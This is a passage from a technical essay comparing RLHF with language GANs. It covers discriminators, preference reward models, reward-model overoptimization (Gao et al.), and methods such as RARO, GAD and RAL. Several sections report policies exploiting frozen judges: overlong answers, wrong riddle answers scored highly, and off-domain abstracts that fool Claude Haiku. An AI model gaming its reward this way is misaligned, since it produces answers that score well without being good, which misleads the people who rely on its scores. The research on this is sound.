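Ziegler and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same models. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which rewards resemblance by measuring word overlap with the human reference, and also had people compare them. On news, the RLHF model had an average ROUGE of 28.7 and the supervised model 31.1, but people preferred the RLHF model in 80% of comparisons. On Reddit posts, the scores were 11.2 and 11.9, and people preferred the RLHF model in 97% of comparisons.

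RLHF did not necessarily lower ROUGE. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF scored higher than the supervised model on both datasets. But labelers preferred the model trained with RLHF alone in 74% of comparisons on news and 80% on Reddit. This disagreement with ROUGE partly reflects the labelers' tendency to reward copying.

InstructGPT's supervised models provide evidence that does not depend on reinforcement learning. Their loss on held-out human answers began to rise after one pass through the data, so by the likelihood test, training should have stopped there. Ouyang and colleagues trained them for 16 passes because people preferred the resulting answers, and the reward model also scored them higher.

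Stiennon and colleagues checked whether a summary's probability under their supervised model could predict which of two summaries a labeler would choose. For pairs written by RLHF models, these predictions were right at most half the time, while the reward model was right 62% of the time. Using a larger supervised model to compute the probabilities did not reliably help.

### What the prompt contributes

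Language GANs usually wrote sentences without a prompt, so all the variety in their output had to come from the generator's random draws. A model that answers prompts gets much of its variety from its users. Information theory splits the total into two parts:

H(Y) = I(X; Y) + H(Y | X)

H(Y), the entropy, measures the variety of all the answers together. I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the part of this variety that comes from differences between prompts. H(Y | X) is the part that remains when the same prompt is repeated.

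At temperature zero, a model always picks its most likely token, so the entropy of its output given the prompt, H(Y | X), is zero. Without a prompt, it writes the same sentence every time, but it can write a thousand different summaries if it is given a thousand different Reddit posts, and a reader of those summaries may notice no lack of variety.

Stiennon and colleagues sampled every model at temperature zero in their final evaluations because labelers rated outputs at very low temperatures best. As a result, neither the supervised models nor the RLHF models produced varied outputs for the same prompt. A GAN researcher who did this would have failed the diversity half of the quality-diversity test.

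The style samples that Ziegler and colleagues printed show that a win rate can fail to reflect repetition across samples. In one story, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The original model continued with an introduction, a request to speak to an officer and an offer of help. In all three continuations from the model trained for positive tone, a police officer smiles at the visitors. Each one fits the instruction to be positive and happy, and the repetition is only apparent when they are compared. Three samples are weak evidence, but later researchers measured the loss of variety in RLHF models directly.

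A model's win rate does not fall if it repeats the same answers across separate requests, which matters for some uses. A user who asks for five story ideas on Monday and five more on Tuesday would like ten different ideas. In InstructGPT's reward-model dataset, labelers classified about 46% of the prompts as requests to generate text, such as stories and advertisements, and another 11% as brainstorming.

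An RLHF model could therefore fail the test that researchers set for language GANs. Its probabilities may be too concentrated, and it may write in a style that labelers like but people seldom use. InstructGPT's benchmark results are consistent with some drift away from ordinary text. On SQuADv2, a reading comprehension test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 64 without examples in the prompt. The supervised model scored 58, and the version trained with plain RLHF scored 44. Adding the likelihood of pretraining text to the objective raised the RLHF score to 60. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can get worse at answering questions for reasons that have little to do with how well it matches human text.

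### Is the success only a change of goal?

Part of RLHF's success comes from having a different goal. Language GANs had to write well and cover the full range of what people write, so losing variety counted as a failure. RLHF models had to respond well to a prompt, and the main evaluations did not penalize them for losing variety. If researchers had tested how closely the models' outputs matched the distribution of human text, they might have considered RLHF another disappointment.

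But a change of goal cannot explain the whole difference, because language GANs did not clearly beat likelihood-trained models on quality either. Their apparent lead disappeared when Caccia and colleagues lowered the likelihood-trained model's temperature, and human raters in a study by Semeniuta and colleagues did not clearly prefer the GANs' text.

RLHF passed the check that the GANs had failed. Stiennon and colleagues compared their RLHF models with supervised models at temperature zero, the setting labelers liked best, and the RLHF models still won clearly, so a lower temperature alone cannot account for their lead. Ziegler and colleagues also sampled their supervised models at reduced temperatures, 0.5 for news and 0.7 for Reddit. The InstructGPT paper selected its supervised models by the reward model's score rather than by likelihood, which prepared them for the same test as the RLHF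 models.

The supervised models were at a disadvantage because they learned from less of the labelers' work. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons, while their supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a fair comparison, they would have had to pay labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, then train a supervised model on those. They acknowledged this but found it too expensive. InstructGPT has a similar imbalance, since its RLHF models learned from both the contractors' example answers and their rankings, while its supervised models learned only from the examples.

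In the three studies, people preferred answers from models trained with both human comparisons and reinforcement learning to answers from well-tuned supervised models. The studies do not show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the additional human judgments, which no language GAN had received.

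## Does it matter what the judge is trained to tell apart?

A discriminator learns to tell whether a person or the generator wrote a text, while a reward model learns which of two texts a person prefers. This matters because a discriminator gives even a good answer a low score whenever the generator writes it more often than people do. Discriminators still improved large pretrained models in experiments from 2025 and 2026, on tasks where little besides correctness separated the model's answers from an expert's.

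### What a perfect discriminator measures

Let p(y) be the share of answer y in the reference text, which people or a stronger model wrote, and π(y) its share in the policy's output. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the answer adds this much to the discriminator's cross-entropy loss:

−p(y) log D(y) − π(y) log(1 − D(y))

Raising D(y) lowers the first term and raises the second, so the loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at p(y) / D(y) = π(y) / (1 − D(y)). Solving for D(y) gives the optimal discriminator from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)).

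A classifier normally computes an unbounded number, the logit, and then squeezes it into a probability. The logit is log(D / (1 − D)), which for the optimal discriminator simplifies to

log(p(y) / π(y))

A perfect discriminator therefore measures how much more or less often the policy gives an answer than the reference does. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Share in reference text (p) | Share in policy's output (π) | D* | Logit |
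|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | −0.92 |

If the logit is the reward, the policy's average reward is about −0.27, and the advantages of A, B and C are 1.19, 0.27 and −0.64. The policy gradient makes C less likely because the policy overproduces it. This would happen even if C were the best of the three answers, because the calculation doesn't include quality.

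When the policy gives the three answers in the reference proportions, every logit is zero and learning stops.

### What a preference score measures

Suppose people compare the same three answers, and their choices fit Bradley–Terry scores of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.5 for C. C beats A in 82% of comparisons, whether the policy writes C 5% or 95% of the time. A policy trained on these scores writes C more often until the KL penalty outweighs the gain in score.

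The two judges differ most on an answer that never occurs in the reference text. Its p(y) is zero, so the optimal discriminator scores it zero however good it is, but people comparing it with A, B and C might like it best. RLHF can therefore produce answers better than its demonstrations, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues.

The human preferences a reward model is trained to predict don't depend on the policy, but the accuracy of its predictions does. The model learns from a limited set of comparisons and can be badly wrong about answers unlike the ones people compared.

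### Comparing two texts by the same author

A discriminator can use any sign of machine authorship, including those no reader cares about. If a harmless phrase occurs in 90% of a model's texts and 10% of human texts, a discriminator that checks only for this phrase classifies 90% of texts correctly. The policy can then raise its score by dropping the phrase, without writing any better.

The phrase is much less useful if both texts in a comparison come from the same model. In 82% of pairs, both texts contain it or both lack it. In the other 18%, it helps predict the label only if it affects people's choices.

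Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between model outputs, and Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs on samples from a single policy. Stiennon and colleagues also included human-written summaries in their comparisons, so authorship could have been a clue in some pairs. Superficial clues can remain even when both texts have the same author. If labelers tend to prefer longer answers, for example, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

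### How accurate can each judge be?

Discriminators can become very accurate at separating human from generated text. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) cites accuracies of around 97% for both long articles and summaries.

Reward models do much worse at predicting people's choices. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) reports that Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter reward model was 57.4% to 67.5% accurate, depending on the set of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. A similar model trained on the same data for the 2022 paper reached 64.8%.

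One reason is that people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3%. Disagreement varies from pair to pair. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries on which annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous.

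Disagreement among labelers limits how accurate any reward model can be. If labelers agree on 72.6% of pairs and opinion is split in the same proportion on every pair, about 84% of them favor the more popular answer, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A perfect judge would match a single labeler's choice about 84% of the time. If labelers instead all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the limit drops to about 73%.

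RLHF may have succeeded because a reward model can't become near-perfect, so its scores stay spread out. When a GAN's discriminator becomes near-perfect, the reward signal vanishes.

Low accuracy can't be what makes a judge useful for reinforcement learning, because a program that checks the answers to math problems is almost never wrong and is an excellent judge. It gives the policy's samples different rewards by marking some right and others wrong. A judge trained to identify the source of a sample gives the policy's samples more similar scores as it improves, because they all have the same source. Preference labels are useful because they differ among the policy's own samples, and they would be more useful if the labelers didn't disagree.

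A discriminator's accuracy can also depend on narrow clues. Scialom and colleagues trained one on summaries that a generator had sampled at temperature 1, and compared the average probability of human authorship it gave to different texts:

| Text | Average probability of being human |
|---|---|
| Human summaries | 0.79 |
| Generator's summaries at temperature 1 | 0.23 |
| Same generator's summaries at temperature 0 | 0.76 |

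The last two rows come from the same generator with the same parameters. The discriminator had mostly learned to recognize the effects of random sampling, and it scored the generator's most probable summaries almost as high as human-written ones. Scialom and colleagues point out that users often want these most probable summaries, so this discriminator would be a poor reward where accuracy matters most.

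### The same loss can train either judge

RLHF's advantage doesn't come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which works equally well for training a discriminator. Take one text from the reference and one from the policy, and call the reference text the winner. If the two texts are a and b, the probability that a is the reference text is

p(a)π(b) / (p(a)π(b) + p(b)π(a)) = σ(log(p(a)/π(a)) − log(p(b)/π(b)))

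This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(p/π) as the score, so a reward model trained on such pairs learns the logit of the optimal discriminator, up to a constant that doesn't affect the comparisons. In the example above, the model would learn that A is the reference text in 86% of pairs of A and C, even if every reader prefers C.

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method from 2025, trains its discriminator with this loss on pairs of teacher and student answers. The loss is the same one used for an RLHF reward model, but GAD labels each pair as a language GAN would, by which answer came from the teacher. What the judge learns depends on where the pairs come from and who or what picks the winner.

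### Early attempts to avoid human comparisons

In 2020, Scialom and colleagues thought human judgments would make an excellent reward but were impractical to use, so they used a discriminator instead, which needed no further human work. After RLHF became popular, other researchers tried the same substitution on pretrained models.

In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced RLHF's reward model with a discriminator trained to tell expert answers from the policy's. They applied this method, called reinforcement learning with generative adversarial feedback (RLGAF), to two versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Three raters graded the answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad. The best RLGAF model gained a net total of five grades over its starting model, the best RLHF model gained one, and every supervised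 model lost grades overall.

These results are only suggestive, because a net gain of five grades over 30 prompts is small and the methods used different amounts of data and different ways of compressing the model. In an earlier question-answering experiment with GPT-2, the discriminator learned so much faster than the generator that it classified nearly everything as fake, and the generator stopped improving.

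Zhang and colleagues also recognized the problem with the label. A pretrained model already writes some good answers, and a discriminator should not learn to separate those from the expert's. They gave the discriminator fewer samples and training steps than the generator, which reduces the problem but does not change the labels.

SPIN, a method from 2024, trains a model to prefer existing human answers to answers from its own previous version, then repeats the process with the new version. It has no separate discriminator, but its labels still record only whether a human or the model wrote each answer, so the model has nothing left to learn once its answers match the human ones.

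### Changing the label while keeping the discriminator

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) is the most direct test of whether the choice of label matters. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a policy against a discriminator that scores written-out reasoning. Fanconi et al. argue that if the labels record only whether the expert or the policy wrote the reasoning, the discriminator learns to recognize style. They therefore also count the policy's reasoning as a positive example when it reaches the same final answer as the expert. Both the positive and negative examples then include text by the policy, so the discriminator can no longer infer the label from the policy's style.

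On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a policy with 3 billion parameters solved 31% of the problems after training with source labels and 56% after training with labels based on the final answer.

The discriminator's scores changed as the explanation predicts. The correlation between score and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. A randomly chosen correct solution outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 77% of the time, up from 62%.

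Fanconi and colleagues then added expert solutions with deliberate errors to the negative examples, so that expert style no longer guaranteed a high score. The score's correlation with correctness reached 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This hardly changed the number of problems the policy solved, but it made the discriminator better at choosing the best of 16 attempts.

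The experiment shows that a discriminator can fail because of its labels, but it covers only one small model and one dataset. The new labels are also close to a correctness check, because an expert's final answer to a math problem serves as an answer key. In the main experiments, reinforcement learning with an actual check of the final answer beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

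### RARO

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; ICML 2026) kept the source labels and changed what the judge sees. In its method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), the policy writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the dataset contains only expert answers.

This setting weakens the argument that likelihood training makes a discriminator unnecessary. Computing the probability of an expert answer would require summing over every possible piece of reasoning that could precede it, which is infeasible. Cai and colleagues show that alternating between training a judge and training the policy approximates the same goal without this sum, so in theory RARO still aims to match the experts.

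**The single-answer critic.** In their first design, the judge, called a critic, read a question and one answer, reasoned about them and labeled the answer "expert" or "policy". The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy received 1 when the critic labeled its answer "expert". As the policy improves, labeling its answers correctly gets harder, because the critic has no expert answer for comparison. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the critic can only guess.

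Guessing is worse for training than a constant score. An ideal discriminator would give every answer 0.5, so every advantage would be zero and the policy wouldn't change. But the critic outputs a label, so when it guesses, about half of the 16 answers to a question would get a reward of 1 and the rest 0, at random. The advantages would be about 0.5 and −0.5, and the policy would learn from noise.

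In the final design, a pairwise critic receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer together. It either labels one of them as the expert's or declares a tie. On the math tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy a reward of 0.6.

These rewards determine when the critic should declare a tie. If it can identify the expert's answer with 80% confidence, choosing earns it 0.8 on average, more than the 0.55 it gets for a tie. If it can only guess, choosing earns 0.5 on average, so a tie is better. Once the policy matches the expert, the critic does best by always declaring a tie, which gives every policy answer a reward of 0.6. A tie gives the policy no information about how to improve, but it replaces a random reward with a constant one. In practice, the share of ties settled at around 70% after about 150 training steps.

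RARO uses a single language model as both the policy and the critic. Half of the critic's training examples come from a replay buffer, a store of the policy's earlier answers.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of harder math problems. They compared it with reinforcement learning that used a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

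| Task and model size | Starting model | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, where answers are easy to check, RARO came close to the results of training with a verifier, but it needed more training steps because the critic had to learn its task first. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can mean solving the whole problem, RARO achieved 55% to 60% of the improvement over the starting model that training with a verifier did.

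**Ablations.** Cai and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the smallest model on DeepMath:

| Version | Problems solved (%) | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4 | Not described |
| No ties | 38.6 | Not described |
| Critic sees one answer | 36.9 | The policy's reward varied widely |
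| Critic doesn't reason before deciding | 35.9 | The critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | The critic's reward swung sharply after about 300 steps, then it declared only ties |

Without the replay buffer, the policy seems to have cycled through a few tricks, returning to an old one after the critic had forgotten it. Each percentage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the effects of ties and of sharing one model could be due to chance. The effects of the replay buffer and the critic's reasoning are larger, and the training curves support them.

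The version with the single-answer critic solved about as many problems as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which reached 35.7%. The best earlier language GANs had also roughly matched likelihood training.

### Why did source labels work for RARO?

RARO's critic compares only answers, not the policy's reasoning. In DeepMath, the expert answer is just the correct final result, such as "y = x", which leaves little room for differences in style. If the policy's answer differs from the expert's, it is usually wrong. Learning to identify the expert's answer is therefore almost the same task as learning to identify the correct one, which probably explains much of RARO's success in math.

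After training, Cai and colleagues used the critic to choose the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament. The policy wrote all 16, so the critic couldn't choose between them by who wrote them. On DeepMath, the tournament raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%, which means the critic had learned something about correctness. A tournament with the same settings raised the starting model's accuracy less, from 44.2% to 50.8%.

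The results were different for poetry, because style is much of what makes a poem good. Cai and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 compare the results with the originals. The largest RARO model won 25% of these comparisons, against 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. But its reward rose and fell repeatedly during training, which the researchers compared to the instability of earlier GANs. Using the critic to judge a tournament between 16 of the policy's poems left the win rate at 25%, so the critic was little help in choosing among them.

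Source labels don't guarantee good results even in math. Cai and colleagues also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate judge. Like SPIN, their version treated the expert's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser in every pair. After three rounds, the largest model solved 32.8% of DeepMath problems, down from 44.2% before any training. The drop may have another cause, since the DPO models started from a supervised model that had learned to answer without reasoning.

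### Is a preference label necessary?

RARO shows that a judge can improve a pretrained language model without human preferences. Source labels can be enough when the expert's answers are good and differ from the policy's mainly in quality. When style reveals the source, the discriminator needs other labels, as in R-AIRL, or an additional reward alongside its own. VARL, another recent adversarial method, did not improve a model's bug-fixing accuracy when the discriminator provided the only reward.

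The labels therefore explain only part of why language GANs failed. SeqGAN's discriminator and RARO's critic both learned from source labels, but RARO started from a pretrained model, used a KL penalty and had a critic that could reason about the answers. Any of these differences could have made the labels more useful.

Preferences matter most when the goal is to do better than the available examples. If a policy reproduced the distribution of expert poems exactly, a perfect discriminator would give it no signal for improving, but a reward model trained on human choices could still score better poems above worse ones.

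## Did freezing the judge make training work?

Freezing the judge simplifies training, but it can't explain RLHF's success on its own. A policy trained long enough against a frozen judge finds bad answers that score well. In a 2025 experiment, this happened with a frozen discriminator after about 300 training steps, while a co-trained one kept working. Freezing harms reward models less because people's preferences stay the same when the policy changes, whereas an ideal discriminator's scores change with the policy.

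### What a fixed reward offers

Freezing the judge makes training the policy an ordinary optimization problem, because each answer keeps the same score throughout. A rising average reward therefore means the policy is improving by the judge's standard. In a language GAN, the average reward can fall either because the generator got worse or because the discriminator got better.

A fixed reward also prevents the two networks from chasing each other. Let x be how much more often the policy uses some harmless phrase than people do, and let y be the judge's penalty for the phrase. The judge raises y when the policy overuses the phrase, and the policy cuts back when y is positive:

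x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

If the policy and the judge start at x = y = 0, where the policy uses the phrase as often as people do and the judge ignores it, they stay there. If they start anywhere else and update at the same time, they circle this point. The policy overuses the phrase, then avoids it, then overuses it again. Each circle takes about 63 steps and ends about 37% farther from the point than it began. Cai and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed RARO's replay buffer and the policy began returning to old tricks.

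Freezing y stops the circling. But if researchers freeze the judge while y is positive, the policy uses the phrase less at every step, even after it is already using it less often than people do.

Freezing the judge also removes the need to balance two models as they train. Researchers can train a reward model until its predictions on held-out comparisons stop improving, before training the policy. In a GAN, the discriminator can become too good for the generator, as happened when Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 discriminator classified nearly everything as fake.

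### How a frozen reward model fails

A frozen reward model was trained on answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. As training makes other answers more common, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. Its mistakes on this text matter more because the policy moves toward whatever scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Asking people to grade answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against a frozen proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

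They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in the main experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For one riddle, a proxy with 12 million parameters made these choices:

| Answers sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
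| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was correct, but with more samples it gave higher scores to wrong answers. Results for a single question are noisy, as the last row shows, but the same rise and fall appeared clearly in averages over many questions.

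### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the average gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured this distance as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy in natural-log units. For best-of-n, the distance has an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. The two curves are

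R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization pays off at first, and β how quickly the gains wear out. Both depend on the reward model and on the method of optimization. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to 60,000.

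Calculus gives the location of each peak. The best-of-n curve is highest at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β times d. Here are two made-up reward models with α = 1:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 7.4 | 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 55 | 148 |

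In the reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across reward model sizes, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. A modest drop in β lets the policy move much farther before it starts to get worse, so larger reward models allowed more optimization and a higher peak.

More comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000, the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved them, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Making the policy larger changed little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, though the larger one started from a higher score and gained less.

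Random errors in the reward model would not produce this decline. If true quality and error followed independent bell curves of equal width, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, so the policy would still improve, though more slowly than its reward suggested. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline comes mainly from reward models being wrong about answers outside their training data. They associate this failure with β and random error with α.

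The experiment can't show how far real RLHF can go before answers get worse. The gold model is itself a learned judge, and it scored the pothole slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what they want. The proxies may also share some of the gold model's mistakes.

Training on a fixed dataset can stop helping even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The curve that described overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

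### A frozen discriminator

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct comparison between a frozen and a co-trained discriminator. Its method, GAD, trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher model when only the teacher's text is available. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained 200,000 prompts with the teacher's answers.

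GAD starts from a copy of the student with an added output for the score, which serves as the discriminator. Training then has two stages:

1. For one pass through the data, train the student by likelihood on the teacher's answers, and train the discriminator to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. For two more passes, sample eight student answers to each prompt, update the student with GRPO using the discriminator's scores, and update the discriminator on the new answers.

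To test a frozen discriminator, Chi and colleagues first gave the student its usual warm-up. They then held the student fixed while training the discriminator for two passes on its answers, froze the discriminator and began reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to test prompts from the same source averaged 329. Training showed no such failure over thousands of steps when the discriminator was trained alongside the student.

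The optimal discriminator's formula helps explain why freezing failed so quickly. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, A had the highest logit, so if the logits never change, the policy gets the most reward by writing A every time, even though A makes up only half of the reference text. With a co-trained discriminator, A's logit would fall to log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, once the policy wrote A 90% of the time, and the policy would start to write A less.

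A frozen discriminator therefore gives the policy a direction to move in but no stopping point. If the teacher's answers were slightly longer than the student's, for instance, the discriminator could keep rewarding length after the student had caught up. In principle, a strong KL penalty could provide the stopping point. With a perfect discriminator and a penalty weight of 1, the terms involving the starting policy cancel and the best policy matches the teacher exactly, but Chi and colleagues used a weight of 0.001.

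The same objection doesn't apply to a frozen preference model. If people like C best, the preference model should reward writing C every time, at least when users only need one good answer. The problem comes when the preference model is wrong about what people like. GAD's experiment shows the danger of freezing a classifier that separates a teacher from one version of a student, but we can't infer from it how long a reward model trained on human preferences would have stayed useful.

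### How well did co-training work?

Chi and colleagues mainly evaluated GAD with GPT-4o, which wrote its own answer to each prompt and then graded that answer and the student's. A score of 50 means that both received the same grade. On held-out prompts from the dataset used for training, the results were as follows:

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on teacher's answers | GAD |
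|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also came first on three other sets of prompts. On one of them, Dolly, supervised fine-tuning made all three Qwen students slightly worse, while GAD improved them. People also compared answers from three of the students. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

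The automatic scores should be read with some caution. The largest student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7, which is odd for a model that learned by imitation. The student's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third more than the teacher's, and GPT-4o had instructions to consider the level of detail when grading. For each model, Chi and colleagues also chose the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length.

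In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) later retrained two of the students and also found that GAD beat supervised fine-tuning. They had three other models grade the students. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD scored higher in all six combinations of student and grader, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. The average lead was about 1.3 points, almost the same as Chi and colleagues found for these two students.

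Supervised fine-tuning reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than GAD did but got lower scores, so GAD's student was not simply copying the teacher's wording. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, supervised fine-tuning spread the student's probability over everything the teacher produced, while GAD concentrated it on the part the student could imitate well.

Co-training still depended on a good start. Chi and colleagues removed parts of GAD and measured the effect:

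| Student and version | Same prompt source as training | Average on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, supervised fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion, full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion, no student warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion, no discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 3 billion, supervised fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3 billion, full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3 billion, ordinary GAN loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |

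When the student skipped its warm-up, its answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could easily tell them apart. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up was worse. The student had already finished its supervised training, and it hardly improved because the discriminator guiding it had learned nothing yet. A judge trained alongside the student therefore has to be kept in balance with it, while a frozen judge does not.

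The last comparison replaced the discriminator's pairwise Bradley–Terry loss with the cross-entropy loss of earlier language GANs, and most of GAD's advantage over supervised fine-tuning disappeared. In theory, both losses lead to the same ranking of answers to a given prompt, so the difference must come from how training works in practice. Chi and colleagues attribute it to more stable training with the pairwise loss.

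### A frozen language model as judge

Freezing the judge also failed when no one had trained it for the task. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write abstracts of scientific papers. All the reference abstracts came from medicine and biomedicine, but the prompt asked only for a plausible abstract, so the model had to learn from its rewards to write about those fields.

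The frozen judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. It was given one real and one generated abstract, told that the real ones were medical or biomedical, and asked to pick the real one. The policy earned a reward of 1 if Haiku chose the generated abstract and 0 otherwise.

The average reward rose steadily, but after 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Each had its own wording, measurements and statistical tests. The researchers counted environmental toxicology as biomedical only when it was clearly connected to health or disease, so this subject was outside the reference domain. Haiku still mistook many of these abstracts for real medical research.

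Under the researchers' method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge scored the abstracts instead. Nearly all of them became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. When the policy starts to repeat one theme, a co-trained judge can learn to treat the repetition as a sign that an abstract is machine-written. Haiku judged each pair separately, so it could not detect that the policy kept producing abstracts about oysters.

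The frozen and co-trained judges also differed in other ways. The co-trained judge was a different model, had learned from thousands of real abstracts, and gave a probability for one abstract at a time instead of a win or loss in a pair. A fairer test would have been to freeze RAL's own judge partway through training and continue training against it.

### RLHF often refreshed its judge

In RLHF, researchers can correct a judge's mistakes by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which collects more during training.

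In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared offline training, which froze the judge, with online training, which kept updating it with new human comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one 71% of the time. The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. On the style tasks, offline training worked about as well as online training, which the researchers suggested might be because those tasks needed very little data.

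A frozen judge can be good enough when the goal is easy to learn. On a harder task like summarization, it gave usable results, but they were clearly worse than those from training with fresh comparisons. Researchers still had a practical reason to freeze the judge, because offline training was much simpler to run.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit of refreshing the judge. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total gain is

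R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k reward models in succession, instead of one frozen model, adds βd log k to the gain at distance d. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one frozen reward model gives a gain of 1.36, which is its peak. Four reward models in succession would give 3.24 at the same distance, and the gain would still be rising.

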